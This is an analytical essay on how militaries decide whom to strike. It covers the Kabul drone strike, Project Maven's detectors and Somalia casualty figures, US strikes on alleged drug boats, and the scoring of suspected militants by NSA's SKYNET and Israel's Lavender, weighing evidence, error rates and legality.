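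The decision also depended on how much harm an attack could do. If a strike would kill ten people and a bomb the crew failed to stop would kill 180, the formula used for the checkpoint puts the threshold for firing at about 5 per cent, so a 9 per cent chance that the car carried a bomb would exceed it. But crews following a car may have other choices, such as watching for longer or warning the people guarding the gates. The threshold also depends on how many bystanders are near, which crews can misjudge. The Kabul strike cell thought the courtyard made a strike safer for civilians, but a family lived there.

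When Said reviewed the footage, he found evidence of a child about two minutes before the launch. He stressed that the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for one. He recommended changes to pre-strike procedures for checking whether civilians are present, better information sharing between the strike cell and the people supporting it, and procedures to reduce confirmation bias. One possibility was a red team within the cell to question the prevailing interpretation.

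A red team is a sensible response, but how much it helps depends on what its members know. If they start by assuming that the car belongs to the attackers, they may share the mistake they have been asked to find. It would be better to show one of them the video without saying why anyone is watching, and ask what the driver seems to be doing. An answer such as "running errands" would show how much of the suspicion came from the briefing, though it wouldn't prove that he was harmless. Said did not recommend punishing anyone, and the Pentagon announced that December that it would punish no one.

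### What Maven's detectors added

Project Maven began in April 2017 as an attempt to automate some of the analysis of drone video, since drones had recorded far more than analysts could view. According to Suchman, workers labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, to make the first training set. The resulting software draws a box around an object in the video, gives it a class and records its position. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes these early models as detectors of people and vehicles. Both classes are defined by appearance, so an analyst still had to judge whether the people in a vehicle were fighters.

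There may have been exceptions. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) cites a press report that gave "ISIS pickup truck" as one of the categories. Images can't show who a truck's driver works for, so a detector with that label would have to rely on visible features, such as a gun on the back, that other groups' trucks may also have. But the Pentagon hasn't published the 38 categories, and that phrase could have been a journalist's description.

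Most of the published accuracy figures come from Manson's reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays her finding that the first generation of models, fielded from late 2017, had an accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Kraus says more than half of the early detections were wrong, even after the software had begun to help some users. In February 2024, Manson reported in Bloomberg that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow.

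These figures may measure different things, so they don't clearly show improvement. A program could find 60 per cent of the tanks in an area even if most of the vehicles it labelled "tank" were lorries. None of the figures measures how often analysts drew the right conclusion about the people in a correctly labelled vehicle.

Maven could find things that people missed. During one American raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a more troubling case from October 2019, when special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most of the surveillance was on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

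The attack killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the detector correctly recognised a vehicle, but the people who used the detection were wrong to treat the vehicle as hostile. Without Maven, they might not have noticed it. A better detector gives analysts more objects to judge, and many of the additional ones will be harmless.

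Analysts may also spend less time on each object. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That speed may be reasonable for checking whether a box contains a truck, but it leaves an analyst little time to consider who is driving it.

The Kabul strike took place without help from Maven. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team blamed Google, which had left the project after protests by its employees, and claimed that the ten victims would have lived if the work hadn't been delayed. A detector might have picked up the child whom Said saw in the recording, and that could have stopped the strike. It is less likely to have helped the crew understand the water containers, which they had already seen. The victims might have lived, but the team member was far too confident that they would have.

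### Somalia before and after Maven

On 18 November 2026, Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm from military action, published an analysis of whether such technology had reduced deaths in Somalia. It appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). By Manson's account, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the main results, from which deaths per strike can be calculated:

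| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the earlier death rate per strike had continued, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which would account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes in the first period, chance alone would produce a difference of that size about a quarter of the time.

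The US government had also loosened its rules for strikes. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. Officers lower down the chain of command also gained the power to approve strikes. Retired Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for targeting someone had "changed dramatically". The looser rules were in force for nine months of the "before" period, so comparing the two periods can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the software.

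It's also unclear how much anyone used Maven at first. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, but later began to find some of its detections helpful. The "after" period therefore includes an unknown number of strikes made without Maven. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors played a part, and that the Pentagon seldom reveals which strikes used AI. Comparing the two periods can't show that Maven caused more deaths. But it gives reason to doubt claims that Maven made the campaign much safer, because a large improvement should have been visible unless the other changes hid it.

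The death counts have their own problems. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of Airwars' information from before 2019, and a change in who collected the data could affect how many deaths they found. It can also be hard to tell whose aircraft carried out a strike. The official figures are far lower. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged in February 2020 only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia: the woman and child killed on 1 April 2018. In 2025, the command reported that it had opened a new investigation into their deaths.

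The published article contains no reply from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but, in the remarks quoted, gave no figures for Somalia. Official reviews are unlikely to provide the missing information soon. Airwars, which has examined hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm, says they haven't explored the technology used to select targets. When Airwars asked about a strike on 2 February 2024, a military spokesperson said there was no indication that AI had played any part.

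### Suchman's objection and the case for watching longer

The military case for drones is that they give people more time to watch before acting. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, argued in 2012 that drones made it easier to distinguish a terrorist from a civilian than perhaps any earlier weapon had. A drone crew can watch a man digging in a field long enough to see him plant seeds, while a pilot who passes over once may see only the digging. Robert Work, who founded Maven as deputy defense secretary, similarly argued in 2021 that because people often misidentify targets, the military has a moral duty to test whether AI can do better.

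Suchman objects that such arguments confuse accuracy in hitting a chosen object with accuracy in judging whether that object belongs to the class operators may lawfully attack. Better cameras and guidance improve the first, but in her view they can't fix a category such as "imminent threat" when officials can stretch it to cover anyone associated with a suspected group.

The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that, before 2017, the United States could launch offensive strikes in Somalia only on people who both belonged to the militant group al-Shabaab and posed a threat to the US. Afterwards, membership was enough, so the same man could become a target without doing anything differently. A more accurate detector could have applied either rule, but its accuracy wouldn't show which rule was right.

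Suchman also cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for US drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the Bureau identified 52 as high-value targets, 534 as civilians and 190 as children, and classed the remaining 2,565 as "other". Outsiders could establish so little about this last group, three-quarters of those killed, that Brennan's claim is impossible to check. Because "other" would also include ordinary fighters, the figures don't show that most of the dead were innocent.

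She goes too far when she writes that no technical solution exists. Some of the mistakes in these cases were about visible things. The watchers in Somalia mistook a woman and child for a man, and the crew over Uruzgan missed the women. Better pictures, or software that counts people and estimates their height, could prevent some such errors and help a crew that waits for people to get out of a car. But the Kabul watchers correctly saw a man put heavy containers into a Toyota, and sharper video of the containers wouldn't have shown what he meant to do.

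Evidence that drones reduce harm in practice is also mixed. Using military data, Larry Lewis found that from mid-2010 to mid-2011, drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. This suggests that watching a target for a long time is not enough to prevent civilian casualties. It doesn't show that watching longer is harmful, because the two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions and the drone crews may have had less training.

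To learn more from these operations, the military would need to find out afterwards who the people were. Suchman's 2025 essay describes the journalist Azmat Khan's analysis of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths between 2014 and 2018. Khan found that the military often failed to detect civilians and to investigate on the ground. On her own visits, she found patterns of life very different from those in the assessments. In Kabul, reporters could walk to Ahmadi's house, look for traces of a bomb and talk to his colleagues, and the Pentagon changed its account within three weeks. Luul Dahir Mohamed's relatives told The Intercept in 2023 that they had never received an apology.

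## Boats attacked as drug carriers

Since September 2025, the US military has attacked dozens of small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says were carrying drugs. It has published videos of explosions but very little of the evidence it used to choose the boats. A strike at sea also leaves much less to investigate than the one in Kabul did, because the cargo usually burns or sinks and often nobody survives to say what it was.

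### Fifteen months of strikes

WOLA (2025), a Washington organisation that promotes human rights in Latin America, keeps a running count of the attacks. By 30 November 2026, when a strike in the Caribbean killed six people, it had recorded 70 attacks on 74 boats and 249 deaths. The death count includes 23 people who survived an attack but were not recovered. About two-thirds of the attacks took place in the eastern Pacific.

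Other counts differ slightly. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* gives at least 246 deaths, while UA.News' *US destroys Caribbean boat; 250 killed in total* cites The Hill's count of at least 73 strikes and 250 deaths. The difference is probably due partly to how each source counts missing survivors and attacks on several boats at once.

The US government says the country is in a "non-international armed conflict" with "designated terrorist organizations", according to Turse's *How Many People Has the US Killed in Boat Strikes?* Such a conflict is a war in which at least one side is an organised armed group rather than a state. If one exists, US forces may attack the group's fighters because of their status alone. The administration also calls the strikes lawful self-defence. The Justice Department set out the legal argument in a classified memo,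 which members of Congress were still asking to see in late October 2025, according to *Democrats Condemn Trump Administration for Secrecy on Boat Strikes* (Barnes, Jimison and Mineiro, 2025).

### Three labels for one boat

Officials often apply three labels to the same boat and crew, but each depends on different facts:

| Label | What it depends on | What overhead video can show | What needs other evidence |
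|---|---|---|---|
| "Drug boat" | Cargo | Hull, engines, fuel drums, wrapped packages | What is in the packages |
| "Narco-terrorist" | Membership of a designated group | How many people are aboard and what they are doing | Who they are and whom they work for |
| "Threat to the United States" | Destination and a legal argument | Present course and speed | Later transfers and the final market |

A few of the boats had shapes that revealed their function. US Southern Command's tally for 7 January 2026, which Airwars reproduces, lists 36 destroyed boats, including one semi-submersible and one low-profile vessel. Both types sit low in the water to escape notice, and hardly anyone would choose one for legal cargo. The other 34 were go-fast boats, open speedboats with powerful outboard engines. Fishermen and people carrying passengers use similar boats, and a tarpaulin can cover cocaine, petrol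 or fish. Movement also reveals less about the function of these boats than it does for trawlers.

Southern Command usually says that a boat was on a known trafficking route. This is weak evidence on its own, since other boats use the same waters. For the November strike, it also said that "confirmed intelligence" had revealed the boat's involvement. That could be much stronger evidence, because an informant who watched the loading or an intercepted call arranging the delivery might show what the video can't. But Southern Command didn't say what kind of intelligence it had, and it released no evidence that the boat was carrying drugs.

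Officials have contradicted one another about whether the military knew who was on board. CNN reported that President Trump said the first strike, on 2 September 2025, had hit "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. That December the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are". The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025) cites seven government officials who said the military had admitted the opposite in classified briefings. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman who attended one, told Barnes and colleagues that Pentagon officials said they didn't need to identify individuals and needed only a connection to a designated organisation, even one "three hops away from a known member".

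Not knowing a man's name isn't necessarily a failure of identification. In a war, soldiers may attack an enemy in uniform without knowing who he is. These crews wear no uniform, however, so everything depends on the connection, and three hops is a loose one. If each person leads to 30 new people, the number within three hops of a single gang member is

$$30 + 30^2 + 30^3 = 27{,}930$$

Real circles of acquaintance overlap, so the true number would be smaller, but it could still be much of a fishing town's population. Jacobs's account doesn't make clear what counts as a hop. According to an April 2026 article that Airwars carries, the government says the dead belonged to at least one of 24 or more cartels and gangs but refuses to name them, so outsiders can't check the membership claims.

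The boat destroyed on 2 September wasn't heading for the United States. Bertrand reports in *Boat at center of double-tap strike controversy was meeting vessel* that Admiral Frank Bradley, who oversaw the operation, told lawmakers the boat was going to transfer drugs to a larger vessel bound for Suriname, in South America. The military never located that vessel. The drugs might still have reached American buyers eventually, but no one could tell that from the boat's course.

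In the Pacific, boats from Colombia and Ecuador usually deliver to Central America. Smugglers then take the drugs overland to the United States or ship them to Europe, which receives most of the total volume, according to The Maritime Executive's *As Pentagon Lauds Drug-Boat Strikes, USCG Marks Drug-Bust Milestone*. Trump has also claimed that the strikes destroyed fentanyl, but Jacobs said the Pentagon's briefers admitted that the drugs leaving the region are all cocaine. Cocaine overdoses still killed just under 20,000 people in America in a year, according to Fortune (2025). Whether supplying cocaine amounts to an armed attack is a legal question and can't be determined from sensor data.

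### What a search finds

A military task force in Key West usually detects and follows a suspected boat, then hands over to the Coast Guard, according to gCaptain. A boarding team can open the packages, test the contents, inspect the boat's papers and question the crew. The team can therefore label the cargo without relying on the intelligence that made the boat a suspect.

In December 2025, Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, released a letter in which the head of the Coast Guard reported on 212 suspected smuggling boats stopped between September 2024 and early October 2025. Chuck Hill's CG Blog's *Even as U.S. Blows Up Boats, Coast Guard Captures Others at Sea* (2026) reprints the figures:

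| | Boats stopped | No contraband on board | No contraband and no apparent federal crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 212 | 41 (19%) | 24 (11%) |
| Caribbean only | 69 | 14 (20%) | 11 (16%) |
| Near Venezuela only | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The 14 boats in the last row are too few to say much about Venezuela. Three were empty, so the true share of empty boats could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent.

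Earlier figures were worse. The Coast Guard reported "drug disruptions" in 91 of 125 interdictions (73 per cent) in the 2024 fiscal year and in only 59 per cent in 2021, according to PolitiFact (2025). Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, told PolitiFact that it's unclear whether disruptions include cases where the crew throws the drugs overboard. A 2025 review also found that some records lacked seizure results or required documents.

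An empty boat may therefore have belonged to smugglers who dumped their cargo. The 24 boats with no apparent crime are probably a better measure of mistaken suspicion than all 41, though some of those 24 crews may have been smuggling too. Searching a boat can leave doubt, but it produces far more evidence than blowing the boat up.

CBS News' *Coast Guard seizes over $220 million worth of cocaine* explains that the Coast Guard also destroys some of the boats it stops, to keep them from becoming a hazard to other ships. But it removes the crew and cargo first. A missile strike usually destroys the evidence that would show whether the boat was correctly labeled a drug carrier, and kills the people who could dispute that label. If a fifth of the boats struck had carried no drugs, the official count of drug boats destroyed would probably be the same.

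The lost evidence could also have improved later decisions. Captured smugglers facing a mandatory ten-year sentence used to have a reason to tell prosecutors about routes and employers. Strikes remove that source of information, though so does the Justice Department's February 2025 decision to stop prosecuting most low-level smugglers.

Searching boats rarely seems to require killing anyone. The Coast Guard used no lethal force against the 212 boats, although it used non-lethal force to warn or disable boats on 105 occasions. It says its crews shot and killed only one smuggling suspect in five years.

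### Why the boarding figures may not apply to strikes

The Coast Guard's 19 per cent would mean that about 14 of WOLA's 74 boats carried no drugs, and the 11 per cent would mean that about eight involved no apparent crime. These numbers show how serious the problem could be, but they aren't estimates of how many innocent crews the military has attacked.

The Coast Guard can reasonably stop a boat on modest suspicion, because a mistake mostly wastes time. Caulkins points out that commanders who are about to kill everyone aboard may demand much stronger evidence. If they do, their error rate should be lower. But nobody outside the government knows what standard they apply to cargo, and the standard Jacobs described for people sounds permissive.

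It's also unclear how officials decide whether to destroy a boat or board it. From September to November 2025, the military destroyed 22 boats while the Coast Guard stopped 38. If the military chose the boats with the strongest intelligence against them, the Coast Guard's boarding figures would overstate the military's error rate. If it chose boats mainly because no cutter was nearby, its error rate could be close to the Coast Guard's.

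The military could estimate how often its criteria for a strike select boats without drugs by having the Coast Guard board a random sample of the boats that meet them. If one such boat in ten carried no drugs, the chance of finding drugs on 30 boats in a row would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 per cent. Finding drugs on all 30 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the error rate was below 10 per cent, but it would be little evidence of whether the crews belonged to a terrorist organisation.

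### Survivors, cargo and the names of the dead

At least one struck boat seems to have been carrying cocaine. In September 2025, Dominican authorities said they had recovered 377 packages of it from a speedboat that US forces had destroyed. This supports the label for that boat, but recovered cargo can't give an error rate for the campaign, because a boat may have carried drugs even if no floating packages are found later.

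The Associated Press visited a part of Venezuela that some of the boats had left from and identified four of the dead. Residents and relatives said the men were mostly labourers or fishermen who earned $500 a trip, according to Fortune. That account supports the claim that they were smuggling but casts doubt on the label "narco-terrorist". In May 2026, a group of Latin American news organisations working with Airwars named 20 victims, about a tenth of those killed by then.

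WOLA lists only three recovered survivors. Two came from a semi-submersible attacked in October 2025, and the US Navy held them briefly before sending them to Colombia and Ecuador. Ecuador released its citizen, saying it had no evidence of a crime committed in Ecuador. Jacobs said the United States couldn't hold or try a survivor partly because it lacked sufficient evidence. Evidence too weak for a criminal conviction could still be correct, and a court's standard is higher than a targeting officer's. But in a war the United States could have detained an enemy fighter without convicting him, so releasing a survivor fits poorly with its confidence about membership.

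In one disputed case, Ecuador's navy inspected the fishing boat *La Negra Francisca Duarte II* on 17 March 2026 and found nothing illicit, although the crew didn't match the departure list. The fishermen say that hours later, two armed drones from a US-operated ship set the boat on fire and badly burned two men. The fishermen sued the United States in November. *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike*, by Rios, reports that the Defense Department has denied involvement and that the incident isn't among the attacks the United States acknowledges.

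IBTimes UK's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch reviewed satellite evidence of a fire near the boat's last known position but couldn't establish who launched the drones. The available evidence doesn't yet settle who was responsible, but if the court finds that US forces were, this would be the best-documented mistake about a boat's cargo so far.

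### Two men on a wreck

The strike on 2 September 2025 required a second judgement of intent. The first missiles left two men alive with a floating section of the boat, and later missiles killed them. Three sources told The Intercept (2025) that they read the men's actions as a signal for help, rescue or surrender. Bradley believed that the wreck still held cocaine and that the men could drift ashore or meet another vessel. A source quoted in WDEF's *Survivors in boat strike were trying to climb back onto vessel* said that the men tried to salvage drugs and seemed to be communicating with others.

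Climbing back onto a wreck is poor evidence of a plan to save the cargo, because anyone trying not to drown would do the same. A radio call arranging another pickup would be better evidence, if there was one. The men's intent matters because the Pentagon's law of war manual protects shipwrecked people who refrain from hostile acts, and killing them is a war crime, as KRDO explains. The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress say the men may still have been taking part in the fight.

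### Whether a correct label would make a strike lawful

Some objections concern whether the military identified the boats correctly. Paul argued that if a quarter of Coast Guard searches find no drugs, a policy of blowing up every suspected boat could kill many innocent people. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, accused the United States of killing a fisherman. In January 2026, relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in another strike sued for wrongful death.

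Other critics say that the strikes would be illegal even if every boat were labelled correctly. Jacobs argues that Congress couldn't make them lawful by authorising them, because the United States isn't in an armed conflict with the cartels. Michigan Public (2025) reports that legal analysts broadly agree that the strikes are illegal under American and international law. According to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026), Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, counted 68 strikes and at least 223 deaths up to August 2026 and said that the strikes plausibly amount to crimes against humanity. Britain reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats because its officials thought the strikes were unlawful.

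After a briefing, Senator Mark Warner said he believed US intelligence had "visibility" into drug flows, but he questioned why the military needed to kill people instead of stopping the boats, the Latin Times reports.

If there is no armed conflict, better identification won't make the attacks legal, because police may not kill a suspected smuggler who poses no imminent threat to life, however certain they are about his cargo. To decide whether an armed conflict exists, international courts generally ask whether the armed group is organised and whether the fighting is intense enough to go beyond ordinary crime. Selling cocaine isn't fighting, even though the drug kills many people, and this seems to be the weakest point in the government's public case. Its classified memo may contain a stronger argument.

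If there is an armed conflict, it becomes crucial whether the crew are members of the enemy group, yet officials have made their biggest claims about membership and given the least evidence for them. A fisherman who takes $500 to carry cocaine for a cartel doesn't necessarily become one of its fighters, any more than a civilian who delivers food to an army becomes a soldier. Lawyers might argue instead that the cocaine is the military target because its sale pays for weapons. The United States accepts some attacks on goods that sustain an enemy's war effort, but many other governments and lawyers reject that view. Even if that view applied, commanders would have to consider whether the crew were civilians.

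The government's treatment of the people it captures also weakens its case. The Coast Guard has mostly sent home those it catches on the same smuggling routes, directly or after brief questioning near American ports. In a New York Times article excerpted on Chuck Hill's CG Blog, an agent pointed out that the government kills some smugglers for being "so dangerous and so horrible" but deports others for being "so minor".

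## People scored as militants from phone and movement data

From 2008, long before the boat strikes, the CIA used drones in Pakistan to kill groups of men whose names it didn't know but whose behaviour matched a pattern it associated with militants. In a lecture reported by UCLA, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller contrasted these "signature strikes" with "personality strikes" on known individuals, such as the one that killed Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011. Computer programs can apply the idea behind signature strikes to a whole population by scoring each phone or person for resemblance to known militants.

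### Which signatures make someone a lawful target

Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, noted that most American drone attacks had been signature strikes, yet scholars had hardly examined whether they were legal. He went through the signatures that officials and journalists had described and asked whether a person who fitted each one would be a lawful target in an armed conflict. These are two that he accepted and two that he rejected:

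| Reported signature | Enough for a lawful target? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Yes | Planning a particular attack is part of carrying it out |
| Handling explosives | Yes | Preparing bombs for use is taking part in the fighting |
| Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | No | Civilian men live there too |
| Consorting with known militants | No | Fighters also meet relatives, shopkeepers and doctors |

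The signatures Heller accepted are harder to observe than a man's approximate age or the people he associates with. A drone crew can't see men planning an attack, so it would need an informant or an intercepted call. Sceptical American officials told the New York Times in 2012 that men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers. *Drones, My Lai, and Prosecuting the Powerful* (2012) repeats Heller's view that the "military-age male" signature is unlawful.

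Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. Under that rule, an attack on a group of unknown men would nearly always look correct, because the official count relied on the same signature used to choose the target.

According to Reuters figures quoted in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones from 2008 to 2010 were leaders or organisers of some rank. The rest could have been ordinary fighters, but outsiders had little way to tell.

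### Seven known couriers

In 2015 The Intercept published two sets of leaked slides about SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA). NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a presentation from June 2012, describes a search for couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts had the phone records of a few couriers and wanted to find other phones that "behave similarly" among about 55 million seen in Pakistan. They used metadata, which shows when and where someone used a phone and whom they contacted, but not what anyone said.

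NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), the other presentation, lists behaviour that interested analysts, such as regular visits to particular places, overnight trips, and journeys between Peshawar and Lahore on certain days of the week. They were also interested in people who only received calls, often swapped handsets or SIM cards, or repeatedly switched their phones off. Analysts could also look for people who travelled together and for phones one or two contacts away from a suspect's.

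Most of these signs have ordinary explanations. A cloth merchant may visit the same two cities every other week, and someone without reliable electricity may switch his phone off to save the battery. The program therefore combined many signs, and the courier detector used 80 features of each phone's calls and travel. It deliberately did not follow chains of contacts from known couriers.

The team had only seven couriers' phones to learn from. It first tried averaging their features and ranking other phones by how close they were to the average, which worked poorly. It then used a random forest, which trains many decision trees on different parts of the data and combines their votes. To test this, the team held out one courier's phone at a time, trained the program on the other six and a large random sample of Pakistani phones, and checked how highly the program scored the held-out phone.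 The test used 100,000 random phones, all of which the team assumed were harmless.

When the team set the threshold high enough to miss half of the couriers, 0.18 per cent of the other phones still scored above it. The team then searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these phones to the training data reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.008 per cent. But the team chose them because they travelled the way it thought couriers travel, which partly built the expected answer into the data.

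### A small percentage of 55 million phones

Applied to every phone in the search, the lower rate gives

$$55{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00008 = 4{,}400$$

harmless phones above the bar. The earlier rate of 0.18 per cent gives about 99,000, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out. The number of people would be somewhat different, because some people own several phones and some families share one.

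With 4,400 phones wrongly flagged, the chance that a flagged phone belongs to a courier depends on how many couriers there are. If 100 of the phones belonged to couriers, the program would find 50 of them, and the chance would be about 1 per cent. With 1,000 courier phones, it would be about 10 per cent. It would reach 50 per cent only with 8,800 courier phones, far more than a few leaders in hiding could plausibly use.

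The NSA team also found that the agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. The other 479 had no label. A random choice of 500 would have included fewer than one monitored phone on average, so this is good evidence that the program found phones resembling those that interested the NSA. It doesn't show that the 21 belonged to couriers, and the agency may have been monitoring some of them because of the same travel patterns.

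The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist. The slide lists him as both an employee of the broadcaster Al Jazeera and a member of al-Qaeda, though he denied being a member. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and reported on armed groups. A journalist doing that work has to travel to where militants are and may take similar care with his phone, so his movements could closely resemble a courier's.

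### What was wrong with the test

Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. According to the slides, the team never tested the program on a courier's phone that it had just used for training, which removes one possible objection. The complaint about the sample remains, because seven couriers who work for the same leaders may travel in similar ways. Finding one of them after training on the other six is little evidence that the program could find a courier in another network.

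Seven couriers are also too few to measure a miss rate. A detector that finds four of seven could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 18 to 90 per cent. The false-alarm rate also depends on these seven, because the team calculated it at the score that half of them reached. One more courier with unusual habits could have moved that score and changed the rate greatly.

The slides contain a hint of this instability. Training the program on the extra phones cut its false-alarm rate to less than a twentieth of what it had been, but slightly lowered its score on another measure, which is higher when the program ranks held-out couriers at the very top.

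### From a score to a strike

The slides don't support a claim as strong as Ars Technica's 2016 suggestion that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. They describe preliminary results, and in the process shown in the second presentation, a person evaluates the travel reports and decides which to pursue. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes it as unlikely that the program chose targets alone, and more likely that such analysis was one of several sources for the people who did. Nobody outside the government seems to know how much weight the scores had, or whether the NSA later improved or dropped the program.

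Phone records contributed to some killings. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, quotes former NSA director Michael Hayden: "We kill people based on metadata." But Hayden could have meant using metadata to locate the phone of a man officials had already decided to kill, which is a different task from deciding that an unknown man is a militant.

Even an accurate SKYNET score would not settle whether a person is a lawful target. Just Security warns that relying on metadata could replace a test based on a person's conduct with one based on his contacts. Carrying a letter for al-Qaeda is closer to taking part in the war than sharing a contact with a courier is, but whether the courier is a lawful target may still depend on the letter's contents.

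The article also points out that the Pentagon's law of war manual rejected any legal duty to presume a person is a civilian when there is doubt. The Pentagon reversed this in July 2023, and attackers must now presume people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A score can be part of that information, so the presumption only helps if someone asks how strong the evidence behind the score is.

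### Lavender's definition of a militant

Six Israeli intelligence officers said that scores led much more directly to strikes in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. By their account, a program called Lavender rated almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those characteristics in everyone else. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

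The officers didn't list Lavender's features. But in 2021, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had used a pen name to publish a guide to building a "target machine". His examples of features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

Before the war, the Israeli military hadn't routinely tracked junior fighters, so it had no ready list of them to use as training examples. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who do rescue work. Hamas was both an armed group and the government of Gaza, so thousands of people worked for it without fighting.

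Another source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, is an operative. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's reading of the law of war, which not all governments accept, members of such a group lose their protection as civilians only while they have a continuous role in combat. A rescue worker doesn't have such a role, so the training label included people who weren't lawful targets under that test.

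### How one man gets onto the list

Suppose an ambulance driver in Gaza has never fought. He makes bursts of calls after explosions and drives at night, and some of his contacts are policemen. The scores below are invented, but each row shows a change that the officers or the commander's guide described:

| What changes | His score | Score needed | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training examples are all fighters | 55 | 80 | No |
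| The training examples also include civil defence workers | 74 | 80 | No |
| Officers lower the bar | 74 | 70 | Yes |
| The bar goes back to 80, but the military marks one of his contacts as a militant | 82 | 80 | Yes |

His behaviour is the same in every row. The broader training label raises his score because his calls resemble those of rescue workers, who now count as militants in the training data. The lower bar puts him on the list without any new information about him. In the last row, his score rises because of a decision about a person he knows. If that decision also came from the program, one of its mistakes has helped cause another.

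B., a senior officer quoted by +972 Magazine, said that officers attacked people with lower ratings when they ran short of targets. He said they also defined a Hamas operative more broadly at times, and the program then flagged civil defence workers and police officers.

Lowering the bar also makes the list less accurate, because the people it adds resemble known militants less closely. Suppose the ratings work like this, again with invented numbers:

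| Lowest rating accepted | People on the list | Militants among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |
| 80 | 18,000 | 15,500 | 86% |
| 70 | 27,000 | 18,500 | 69% |

The last change adds 9,000 people, only a third of whom are militants. An officer who remembers that the program was right 95 per cent of the time would greatly overestimate how many of these people are militants.

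### The claim of 90 per cent accuracy

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that it had classified about 90 per cent of them correctly. The military then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake.

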